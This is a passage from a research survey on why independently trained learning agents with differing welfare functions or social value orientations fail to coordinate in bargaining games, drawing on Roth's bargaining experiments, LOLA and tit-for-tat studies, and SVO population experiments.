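Vᵢ(t) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × min over aⱼ of max over aᵢ of rᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Here rᵢ is player i's payoff in one round, aᵢ and aⱼ are the two players' actions, and Vᵢ(t) is the value to player i of all rounds from t onwards. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rounds count for less. Dividing the payoff from one round by 1 − γ gives the value of getting that payoff in every round.

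In the proof, each agent follows its optimal plan unless its partner departs from that plan even once, in which case it permanently switches to the action that holds the partner to its minimax payoff. Two agents with the same plan never depart from it, so they never punish each other and their policies remain optimal.

When the agents have different plans, one of them eventually makes a move that the other's plan does not allow, and the other begins to punish it. The second assumption ensures that the punished agent also starts punishing. Its own plan would have given it more than its minimax payoff, but it cannot get more than that while its partner is punishing it. The partner must therefore depart from the punished agent's plan at some point, and the punished agent then begins to punish the partner. From then on, both agents punish each other.

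In the running game, player 2's agent can limit player 1's payoff to 2 by always playing S, and player 1's agent can limit player 2's payoff to 1 by always playing B. Suppose player 1's agent is utilitarian and player 2's is egalitarian. Their plans would have given their own principals 4 and 2, respectively, so the second assumption holds. In the first round they play B and S, and each sees a departure from its plan. Player 1's agent then punishes by playing B and player 2's by playing S, which they were already doing, so an observer could not tell when the punishment began. Both players get zero forever, well below the limits of 2 and 1 in the proposition.

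If the agents swap principles, the second assumption fails, because the plans give the principals exactly their minimax payoffs of 2 and 1. The unforgiving policies still do badly, because player 1's agent starts with S and punishes with B, while player 2's agent starts with B and punishes with S. Both switch in the second round and keep mismatching.

The proposition shows only that such policies exist. A developer could instead choose a policy that punishes for three rounds and then forgives, which can do just as well in self-play. But if the agents never make mistakes, maximising welfare in self-play gives no reason to prefer the forgiving policy, because neither policy ever punishes. Training that includes occasional mistakes should make unforgiving policies less attractive, since one mistake would lead to punishment for the rest of the game. Because of the first assumption, the result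 also does not directly cover Nash agents that follow a coin flip.

### Asking what "we" should do

*Team reasoning* is a theory of cooperation that seems well suited to coordination problems. A player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?", works out the best combination of actions for the group, and then does its own part.

The usual example is the Hi-Lo game. Two players each get 2 if they both choose high, 1 if they both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. High is the obvious choice, but matching on low is also an equilibrium, and under standard game theory a player should choose high only if it expects the other player to do so. Team reasoners choose high because they both see that matching on high is best for the group. *Team reasoning and the rational choice of payoff-dominant outcomes in games* argues that this can be rational for players who identify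 with a group.

Unlike Hi-Lo, the running game has no outcome that is best for both players. A team reasoner in the running game therefore needs some way to decide what is best for the group, such as a welfare function. The next table replaces the principals' payoffs with the scores each agent's welfare function gives each outcome.

| Agents | Both choose B | Both choose S | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
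| Both utilitarian | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Both egalitarian | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Utilitarian and egalitarian | 5, 1 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The first two rows are versions of Hi-Lo, and team reasoning solves both. The third row is another game of Bach or Stravinsky, but the conflict is now between the agents' principles. The utilitarian agent concludes that "we" should match on B and the egalitarian agent that "we" should match on S, so each does its part in a plan that the other is not following.

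Team reasoning can even make coordination harder here. A utilitarian agent that reasons individually and expects its partner to play S will also play S, because matching on S scores 4 and a mismatch scores 0. A team reasoner that just does its part in the best plan doesn't consider what its partner will play. It could first check whether its partner has the same goal, but if their goals differ, the agents would learn only that they disagree.

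Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, proposes a version of team reasoning that does not require a common utility function. Team members aim at their common interests and can coordinate by following existing practices. In the running example, both players want to avoid a mismatch, so an established practice of matching on S would be enough even if one of them thought B was better. This could work well for agents entering a market with clear customs, but it is less useful in a new market or when developers have trained their agents on different customs.

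### Equal chances or equal money

People also have to bargain when two reasonable ideas of fairness recommend different deals. Some outcomes are *focal points*, which stand out enough that each person expects the other to choose them. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* observes that an equal split can be a focal point, and so can the largest total when possible agreements have different totals. The economist Alvin Roth and his co-authors studied a similar conflict in the laboratory, between giving two people equal chances of winning a prize and giving them equal amounts of money on average.

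In their experiments, two people bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Someone who gets 70 tickets has a 70% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes may differ in value. If the bargainers do not agree before time runs out, neither gets anything. As Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, this design removes the effect of people's attitudes to risk. Each person either wins their prize or does not, so their utility depends only on how many tickets they get. The Nash rule therefore recommends an equal split of the tickets whatever the prizes are worth.

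Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe an experiment they first reported in 1979. Bargainers at separate computer terminals could send each other messages but did not know who they were bargaining with. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Splitting the lottery tickets 50–50 gave both bargainers the same chance of winning, while giving 75 of the 100 tickets to the one with the smaller prize made their expected winnings equal.

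When each person knew only their own prize, the average difference between their shares was 2.5 tickets. When both knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average. This average is a little misleading, because Roth reports that agreements in the games with unequal prizes tended to fall near one or the other focal point.

Competing ideas of fairness do not always prevent agreement. Roth and Malouf also describe a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen, in which pairs sat at a table and divided 60 poker chips. Each chip was worth one cent to one person and two cents to the other. All ten pairs agreed to give 40 chips to the first person and 20 to the second, so each received 40 cents. Roth and Malouf suggest that bargaining face to face may explain why these results varied so much less than their own.

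Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, examined more closely what the bargainers knew. Two people divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. One person's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. An equal split would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. If the first person got 20 tickets and the second got 80, each would expect $4, and the egalitarian rule selects this split if it compares money.

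The experiment had eight conditions. Both players knew both prizes, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or neither did. In half the conditions, the instructions made it common knowledge who had been told what, so that both players knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. In the other half, the players knew only that their opponent might or might not know both prizes.

Roth reports that agreements clustered around the 50–50 split in every condition, with a second cluster around 20–80 only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Disagreement was most common, at 33%, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and the $5 player did not know this. The $20 player might then doubt that the other prize was only $5, and the $5 player could not tell whether the doubt was genuine or a bargaining tactic.

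The 33% disagreement rate therefore reflects missing information as well as competing ideas of fairness. Disagreement was significantly less frequent when it was common knowledge that both players knew both prizes, even though the same two ideas still competed. The experiment also cannot show whether players acted on principle or self-interest, since equal money favoured the $5 player and equal chances favoured the $20 player.

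When $5 players knew both prizes and the information was not common knowledge, they insisted on better terms. They got more tickets in the agreements they reached, but failed to reach agreement more often. These effects cancelled out, so their average payoff was about the same as when they knew only their own prize.

Roth, Malouf and Murnighan found in 1981 that telling people the prizes' value in an artificial commodity had a different effect from telling them the value in money, even though the situations were strategically equivalent. Roth takes this as evidence that a focal point depends partly on a shared sense of which demands are credible. Roth and Schoumaker then showed that bargainers with different expectations obtained different payoffs, and that more than one set of mutually consistent expectations could sustain itself. Separately trained agents could also bring different expectations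 to a negotiation.

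## Experiments with independently trained learning agents

Stastny and colleagues tested these ideas with reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays a game many times and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. They presented this early work in 2021 at two workshops of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and their agents were very small by today's standards. Each agent learned alongside a partner, then stopped learning and played against either that partner or an agent it hadn't trained with.

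*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, compares such agents to a house buyer's representative in an example by the economist Thomas Schelling. The buyer's board has authorised the representative to pay up to $16,000, and it cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house for $16,000. But if the seller has made a similar commitment to $19,000, there is no sale. A trained agent is also committed to a particular way of dividing the gains, even if its developer never meant to make a commitment.

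### The two training methods

The first method is *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its policy in the way that would most increase its payoff if its partner's policy stayed fixed. A LOLA agent takes its partner's learning into account. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* gives the example of an agent, Alice, who calculates how a change in her policy would alter her partner Bob's next learning step, and how that step would affect her.

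Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' long-run payoffs. At each step, player 1 adds the following to θ₁:

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η set the size of the steps. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which player 2 is about to learn, ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how player 1 can change that direction, and ∇₂V₁ is how a change in θ₂ affects V₁. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents learn to reciprocate. The formula has no term for the welfare of both players, so any principle that LOLA agents seem to follow is a by-product of training.

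The second method is the version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat described in the previous section, which learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. The original algorithm always cooperated by maximising the total payoff and punished by acting selfishly. Stastny and colleagues let the developer choose the welfare function, and they trained the punishment policy to minimise the partner's reward. The agent simulates 20 steps of play to decide how long to punish. It doesn't use long simulations to judge whether its partner has defected, because these gave noisy estimates and caused false alarms.

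Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents on the utilitarian function and others on an *inequity-averse* one, which is the total payoff minus a penalty for the gap between the players' recent payoffs. If the penalty in the running game were c times the gap in each round, B would score 5 − 3c and S would score 4, so S would win whenever c is above 1/3. The inequity-averse function therefore stands in for the egalitarian one here, but the two differ. For example, with c above 1, the inequity-averse function would rank payoffs of (2, 2) above (3, 2). Stastny and colleagues say in their draft that they chose these two functions largely because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them, not because either is an especially good account of fairness.

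### The four games and the score

Two of the games contain a temptation to defect but only one natural way to cooperate. The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems.

| Game | Temptation to defect | Disagreement over how to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated running game | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

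In the ordinary Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. Their combined score is highest if each collects only its own colour, but both have an incentive to take every coin.

The asymmetric version has the shared Cooperation coins and single-player Disagreement coins described earlier, with one of each on the grid at any time. A player can punish its partner by waiting instead of picking up its own Disagreement coin. If the punishment is perfect, neither player collects any coins and both get zero.

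Stastny and colleagues needed a measure of success that did not assume one welfare function was correct. They took the set W of functions used in a given game and scored each pair of agents by whichever function was kindest to it:

score = the largest value, over all w in W, of (w(outcome) − w(disagreement)) / (highest possible w − w(disagreement))

Suppose W contains the utilitarian function and an inequity-averse one that selects S in the running game. A pair that always matches on B scores 1 because it maximizes the first function, and a pair that always matches on S scores 1 because it maximizes the second. A pair that never matches scores 0. Agents that alternate between B and S get an average total payoff of 4.5 out of 5, so they score at least 0.9. The score therefore measures how much the agents waste, regardless of who benefits. This suits a study of coordination failure, but it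 would be a poor measure of whether either principal got a fair deal.

### Results in the running game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from different training runs cooperated in every pairing. Separately trained agents also generally cooperated in the ordinary Coin Game. In the two bargaining problems, scores dropped mildly when separately trained agents shared a welfare function and sharply when they did not.

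The draft by Stastny and colleagues gives the payoffs for the running game, based on 40 training runs for each kind of agent. The last column here can be calculated from those payoffs. Player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's is 6 when the agents match on either action and 0 when they don't, so dividing the average of this sum by 6 gives the share of rounds in which they matched.

| Agents | Trained | Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds matched |
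|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Together | 2.69 | 1.34 | 90% |
| LOLA | Separately | 1.30 | 0.70 | 45% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | Together | 3.97 | 1.01 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | Separately | 3.87 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | Together | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | Separately | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | Separately | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

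LOLA agents learned to coordinate with the partners they trained with, matching about equally often on B and on S. When paired with agents they had not trained with, they matched slightly less often than two players would by each tossing a private coin every round.

Most of the jointly trained LOLA pairs ended up near one of three outcomes: always B, always S, or alternating between them. These are the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash outcomes. According to the draft, the agents reach them because they remember only the previous round, which limits them to very simple patterns. This explanation doesn't require the agents to discover principles of fairness.

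Two developers could therefore use identical LOLA code, never think about fairness, and still deploy agents that fail to cooperate with each other. This is not quite normative disagreement as defined earlier, because neither developer chose a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also expect unmodified LOLA to fail in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the same fair coin toss is optimal under every impartial welfare function. The LOLA results support the claim that bargaining problems have many incompatible conventions more strongly than the claim that differing principles cause failure.

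The results for the tit-for-tat agents separate these two causes. Failures between independently trained agents almost disappeared when they shared a welfare function, and cooperation failed completely when they didn't, whichever player had which function. This contrast is nearly built into the design, because these agents don't respond to a mismatch unless their partner gains from it. The experiment confirms that the algorithm doesn't escape the problem by accident, but it doesn't show how a more flexible learner would behave.

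### Results in the asymmetric Coin Game

The asymmetric Coin Game is a less predictable test because agents must learn to move around a grid and detect defection. Stastny and colleagues report these average scores for separately trained tit-for-tat agents, each with a single welfare function. They also tested agents with several welfare functions, which a later section covers.

| First player's agent | Second player's agent: utilitarian | Second player's agent: inequity-averse |
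|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A mixed pair can do very badly or quite well, depending on which agent is in which seat, so the average of its two scores, 0.52, describes neither case. With the inequity-averse agent in the first seat, the mixed pair did better than two utilitarian agents, which scored 0.82. The utilitarian pair's score also shows that some of the losses in this game are not caused by differing principles.

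The paper's text doesn't explain the difference between 0.12 and 0.92 or state which player benefits more from the Cooperation coin. The likely explanation is that the coin favours the first player. An inequity-averse second player would then sometimes take a Disagreement coin to even out the payoffs. Its utilitarian partner would lose out, treat this as defection and punish it, which fits the mistaken punishments described earlier.

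If the agents swap roles, the inequity-averse agent benefits more from the Cooperation coin. It is willing to let its partner sometimes take a Disagreement coin, but its utilitarian partner keeps heading for the Cooperation coin. This departs from the inequity-averse plan, but at the partner's own expense, so there is no defection to punish. The two can keep collecting Cooperation coins together and score well by the utilitarian measure.

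Swapping the agents' principles has the same effect in the previous section's game with joint and solo jobs. Player 2's agent, now utilitarian, never takes a solo job, and its egalitarian partner has no reason to refuse the joint one. They get (4, 1) every round and waste nothing.

There is also a more general reason to expect that it matters which player has which agent. Suppose two agents with the same welfare function are in equilibrium, so neither player could gain by replacing its agent alone. If player 1's agent is utilitarian and player 2's is inequity-averse, player 1 cannot get more than it would from an inequity-averse pair. Otherwise, player 1 could gain by replacing its agent in that pair with the utilitarian one. For the same reason, player 2 cannot get more than it would from a utilitarian pair. With the payoffs of the running game, these limits are 2 and 1, so the players'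 total is at most 3. If the agents are swapped, the limits are 4 and 2, which don't rule out any outcome.

The running game still gives zero in both seatings because the two plans never call for the same action. In the asymmetric Coin Game, both plans involve collecting Cooperation coins, so the agents have something to agree on. Changing which player benefits more from the Cooperation coin would test this explanation. If it is right, the low score should move to the other seating.

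### Discarded runs and relabelled agents

In some of the utilitarian training runs in the running game, the agents wrongly learned to match on S. Stastny and colleagues discarded these runs, as a careful developer would, since the fault is obvious in self-play. But the results therefore cover only agents that learned their assigned principle and don't show how often training fails to teach it. A developer who skipped the check could deploy a supposedly utilitarian agent that always mismatches with agents that did learn the utilitarian principle.

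In the asymmetric Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues dropped LOLA runs in which neither agent became competent at picking up coins. Most of the remaining agents reached fairly equal outcomes, and none were clearly utilitarian. The researchers therefore labelled those a little closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" after the fact. The two groups barely differed, and pairing agents from different groups caused little additional failure. For this game, the evidence that differing principles cause failure comes almost entirely from the tit-for-tat agents. The paper gives no margins of error for the scores in the table above.

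The researchers also tuned the training settings for the best results in self-play. This is realistic, because a developer without access to the other side's agent has little else to tune against. But it may also make agents more specialised to their training partners, so a developer who trained against a wider range of partners could see fewer failures even with the same welfare function.

The tit-for-tat agents depend especially on the assumption that agents know each other's rewards, because they use those rewards during play as well as during training. If they had to estimate the rewards, they would sometimes misjudge who was defecting, even when they shared a principle. All four games have only two players, so the experiments don't show whether a third agent would help the others settle on one outcome or add another competing principle.

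### Later tests of learning agents

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments, or a later study that pairs separately trained reinforcement learners with different stated welfare functions. Researchers have since developed several methods for *opponent shaping*, which means influencing how a partner learns, as LOLA does. They have mostly tested these methods in social dilemmas, but some of the results are relevant to the 2021 findings.

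*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) qualifies the reassuring result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each comparison in 2021 used a single algorithm, whereas two companies might well use different ones. The 2023 paper includes cross-play between different shaping methods in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents averaged 16.48 per episode when both were trained with a method called SHAPER, and 16.25 when both were trained with another, M-FOS. When SHAPER agents played M-FOS agents, they averaged 7.32 and the M-FOS agents 5.08. Agents do not always score lower against a different method, since those trained with a third method scored zero against each other and 20.23 against SHAPER agents. Still, agents trained with different methods can fail to cooperate even when there is an obvious way to do so.

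*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger tournament that included Chicken. Players get 3 each if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each player prefers to be the one who drives straight, so this is a bargaining problem. SHAPER averaged only 0.26 per round against M-FOS, which averaged 0.06, so they crashed almost every time. DUOS, the paper's new method, did no better against either of them, although it averaged 2.92 against copies of itself and about 2.4 against a version of LOLA.

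These crashes probably didn't result from normative disagreement, although they look like it. Chicken is symmetric, and the four welfare functions compared earlier all favour mutual swerving, which gives equal payoffs totalling 6. An agent that always drives straight is trying to get the best outcome for itself. SHAPER and M-FOS also did badly against copies of themselves, unlike the tit-for-tat agents of 2021. Lee and colleagues suggest that both methods may have learned mainly to exploit opponents because they had trained only against simple learners that give way.

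The same study gives reason for caution about results that nobody has repeated. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reported state-of-the-art cooperation across a range of social dilemmas. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the method's Prisoner's Dilemma result in any of six training runs. They had to rebuild the experiment because its code was not public, so errors in their reconstruction may explain the failure. Another method, LOQA, worked in one of three runs with its published settings and in none of three with the settings in its released code.

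*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that quickly reached the highest total payoff in three matrix games with asymmetric payoffs. But these results come from self-play, where the utilitarian tit-for-tat agents of 2021 also did almost perfectly.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) pairs different kinds of agents in the Battle of the Sexes. One kind played a best response and had no reason to switch actions when it was earning nothing. It got its preferred match against every agent that learned during play. These pairs avoided the permanent mismatch of the 2021 experiments only because the learning agent adapted to the other's choice.

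## Agents with different social value orientations

The welfare functions compared so far are all impartial between the principals. Many researchers instead train agents that care about others to some degree, which they measure with a concept from psychology called *social value orientation* (SVO). SVO is the weight someone gives to their own payoff relative to other people's, usually written as an angle. An agent is selfish at 0°, prosocial at 45°, and altruistic at 90°, where it cares only about others' payoffs. At a negative angle, it is competitive and prefers others to lose.

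*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) connects SVO to interdependence theory from social psychology. According to this theory, people adjust a game's stated payoffs (the "given matrix") to reflect how much they care about each other, then act on the resulting "effective matrix".

In the running game, agents with different angles sometimes fail to coordinate, as agents with different welfare functions can, but two agents with the same angle can fail just as badly.

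### Two ways to turn an angle into a reward

The simpler formula is linear:

reward = cosθ × own payoff + sinθ × other's payoff

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses this version, averaging the others' payoffs when there are more than two players. At 45° the two weights are equal, so the agent makes the same choices as a utilitarian.

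McKee and colleagues instead give each agent a target. They describe the split of payoffs by a *reward angle* φ, whose tangent is the others' average payoff divided by the agent's own. The agent then loses reward in proportion to the distance between φ and its SVO:

reward = own payoff − w × |θ − φ|

The weight w sets how much the agent cares about matching its target angle. The reward angle is 45° whenever payoffs are equal, whether everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 100. An agent with a 45° target and a large w therefore seeks equality, although it still prefers a higher payoff for itself when the ratio of payoffs stays the same.

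In the running game, a match on B gives player 1 a reward angle of about 14°, because player 2 gets a quarter as much, and a match on S gives 45°. A player 1 agent with a 45° target therefore values B at 4 − 31w and S at 2, so it prefers S when w exceeds about 0.065 per degree. Player 2's agent prefers S at any w, because S gives it a higher payoff and an equal split.

Two 45° agents therefore match on B under the linear formula and on S under the target formula with a large weight. If the two developers use different formulas, the agents never match, even though both developers could truthfully call their agents prosocial and report an SVO of 45°. With a small weight, even two agents that use the target formula mismatch, because player 1's agent still prefers the larger payoff for itself.

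### Thresholds in the running game

Under the linear formula, player 1's agent values a match on B at 4cosθ + sinθ and a match on S at 2cosθ + 2sinθ, so it prefers B when θ is below about 63° (tanθ < 2). Player 2's agent values a match on B at cosθ + 4sinθ and a match on S at 2cosθ + 2sinθ, so it prefers B when θ is above about 27° (tanθ > 1/2).

Suppose each agent always plays its part in the match it prefers. The table gives the payoffs, with player 1's first.

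| Player 1's agent | Selfish partner (0°) | Prosocial partner (45°) | Altruistic partner (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (0°) | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Prosocial (45°) | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Altruistic (90°) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two completely altruistic agents clash just as two selfish agents do, except that each wants the other's favourite match instead of its own. Their effective payoffs are 1 and 4 for a match on B and 2 each for a match on S, which is the running game with the players' positions reversed.

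A prosocial agent acting for player 1 also fails to coordinate with a partner whose social value orientation is below 27°. It plays B because B has the larger total payoff, and B also favours player 1. Player 2's agent cares too little about player 1's payoff to play B. If the agents swap places, the prosocial agent accepts the smaller payoff that B gives player 2, and both agents play B.

A selfish agent and an altruist both prefer whatever is best for the selfish agent's principal. More generally, two linear agents rank outcomes identically in every two-player game if their angles add to 90°. With angles of 20° and 70°, for example, both agents put a weight of about 0.94 on the first agent's payoff and 0.34 on the second's. Agents with equal angles are guaranteed to agree only at 45°. At any other angle, each agent weights its own payoff differently from how its partner does, so they may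 rank outcomes differently.

A difference in angle is therefore a poor predictor of failure. If each agent's angle is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 90°, two agents with independent angles prefer different matches about 42% of the time. Two agents that share a single random angle prefer different matches about 59% of the time, because they prefer the same match only when that angle is between 27° and 63°. McKee and colleagues quote a similar observation from interdependence theory. In many games where each person would benefit from the other being prosocial, a person whose partner is already prosocial does better by following their own interests than by becoming prosocial too.

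A fixed angle also doesn't always correspond to a fixed principle. An egalitarian agent plays S in either position, but a linear SVO agent would need an angle above 63° as player 1 and below 27° as player 2 to do the same. No angle makes the shared coin toss the agent's single favourite outcome, because one of the two matches always has the highest weighted total, apart from ties. The Nash rule therefore has no SVO equivalent in this game.

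### When helping becomes excessive

In the running game, altruists fail by deferring to each other. When agents can choose how much to do, altruists may instead help too much.

Suppose two people choose efforts x and y. Each gains 0.4xy from their joint effort, but straying from an effort of 1 costs the first person ½(x − 1)² and the second ½(y − 1)². If both have the same angle θ and use the linear formula, the first person's best effort is

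x = 1 + 0.4(1 + tanθ)y

The second person's formula is the same with x and y exchanged. More effort from either person makes more effort worthwhile for the other, and the effect is stronger at larger angles. Solving the two equations gives the effort levels at which neither person wants to change their own effort, and these determine the payoffs.

| Angle of both people | Effort each | Payoff each |
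|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 45° | 5 | 2 |
| 55° | 35 | −87 |

At about 56.3° the equilibrium effort becomes infinite. Each person still has a single best level of effort given the other's, but whenever one person works harder, the other's best level rises too.

Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria of Two Player Quadratic Games*, study this effect in a general class of games where costs depend on the squares and products of the players' actions. They show that equilibrium actions can grow without limit at particular combinations of angles, even when both players are trying to help. They can rule this out only in limited cases, such as when both players have angles of 45° and each player's cost function is bowl-shaped in both players' actions taken together.

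Their main example resembles two vehicles crossing paths. One agent wants to go left to right and the other bottom to top, and each agent's objective penalizes effort, straying from its route and being close to the other. When both agents have a social value orientation angle of 22.5°, their paths are close to those of selfish agents. But when they share an angle of about 38° or 57°, the equilibrium becomes unbounded.

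This happens even when the angles are equal, so a mismatch in orientation can't be the whole cause. The example uses a cost function that keeps falling as the agents move further apart, whereas a real driver gains nothing from extra distance once a collision is impossible. This difference may explain some of the extreme behaviour. Calderone and Oishi also leave open whether agents that gradually adjust their actions would reach such equilibria.

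### Populations that learn together

McKee and colleagues tested groups of agents with mixed orientations in two games where agents collect apples for 1 point each. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so a patch never recovers once a group picks its last apple. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when a nearby river becomes too polluted, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river. In both games, agents can also give up 1 point to deduct 50 from another player's score.

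The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and repeatedly drew groups of five to play together. Some populations were uniform, with every agent at the same angle of 0°, 45° or 90°. Others had angles that varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives the average total score, which McKee and colleagues call collective return, and an equality score that is 1 when all agents earn the same positive amount.

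| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

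In Cleanup, the mixed populations with an average orientation of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists, and their earnings were distributed far more equally. This is evidence against the idea that mixed orientations cause failure. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the most, but a few agents got most of the apples.

The altruists faced their own version of the deadlock, because they all wanted the others to receive the reward but somebody had to collect it. The low equality scores suggest how they resolved it. During training, most agents specialised in supporting the group while a few collected the apples. In the running game, this would correspond to one altruist learning to accept its own favourite match.

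The experiment is weaker evidence that diversity itself helps. McKee and colleagues did not train uniform populations at 75°, so the mixed population's success in Cleanup may come from its average angle rather than its spread. They trained both kinds of population only at an average of 45°, where the mixed populations did slightly better in HarvestPatch and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread was associated with a higher median score in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but there was no significant association in Cleanup.

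The agents in these mixed populations also differed only modestly. Their angles averaged 75°, with a standard deviation of at most 11.3°, so most agents were fairly altruistic and few or none were selfish. Even these differences were related to the roles agents took on. In one successful population for each game, agents with larger angles cleaned more of the river in one game and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch in the other.

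Agents that learn together can also benefit from differences unrelated to their values. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population whose agents all learned at the same rate ended up always defecting, while one with varied learning rates reached a forgiving form of tit-for-tat.

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) paired agents that had different types of moral reward. These included utilitarian agents, "deontological" agents, which lost reward for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and "kind" agents, which gained reward whenever they cooperated. These agents always ended up cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best if they both cooperate but are safer defecting. Their moral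 rewards all favored cooperation in these games, so the agents had no normative disagreement despite their different values.

An agent that cared only about equality did worse, even with a copy of itself. Two such agents ended up defecting together in 50% of runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 40% of Chicken and 48% of Stag Hunt. Mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, so their reward did not favour the better outcome. Some of their poor performance was probably due to slow learning, since they moved towards full cooperation in longer Prisoner's Dilemma runs. The target formula that McKee and colleagues use avoids this indifference between equal outcomes by including the agent's own payoff.

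In a follow-up, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used larger populations and let agents choose their partners. They trained nine populations of 16 agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of eight other types, including selfish and deliberately harmful ones. Cooperation reached about 70% when the largest group was utilitarian or kind.

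When most agents were deontological, cooperation settled at about 60%, even though those agents almost always cooperated. Their only rule was not to defect against a cooperator, and they could most reliably avoid breaking it by choosing partners that defected. They therefore sought out aggressive agents, which exploited them. The deontological agents would have done well with each other, so the failure came from the combination of a badly specified rule and partner choice.

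### Agents that have not trained together

All of these populations had a chance to settle into roles before the researchers measured the results. Two altruists in the running game could do the same if they trained together. Both matches are equilibria in their effective game, and after a mismatch either altruist would score more on its own measure by giving way, so one would probably learn to do so. But an altruist from another training run might have learned the opposite role, and the pair would then mismatch, as happened with the LOLA agents in the previous section.

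McKee and colleagues constantly changed the groups of five, so agents couldn't rely on a fixed set of partners, but all the partners came from the same population. Their results show that agents with different orientations can learn to work together. This is compatible with the running game, which shows that such agents may fail to work together if they haven't learned together. A direct test would put agents from separately trained populations in the same group and compare groups with equal angles to groups with unequal angles.

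Madhushani and colleagues come closer to this by testing agents with unfamiliar partners. They trained agents with SVOs of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, plus one at 90° in a five-player game, and then stopped those agents from learning. Next, they trained a selfish agent to respond as well as possible to these fixed partners and tested it with a standard set of new ones. In the two-player games, the new partners included agents that always cooperated, always defected or reciprocated.

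The table compares this agent with one that trained only with selfish partners. It shows each agent's average score over all tests, where the best agent in each test scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Game | Trained with mixed SVOs | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

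In Stag Hunt, the agent trained with varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while the agent trained with selfish partners simply defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fixed partners cooperated or defected regardless of what the agent did. Defecting was the best response to all of them, so the agent learned to always defect and did not learn to cooperate with partners that reciprocate.

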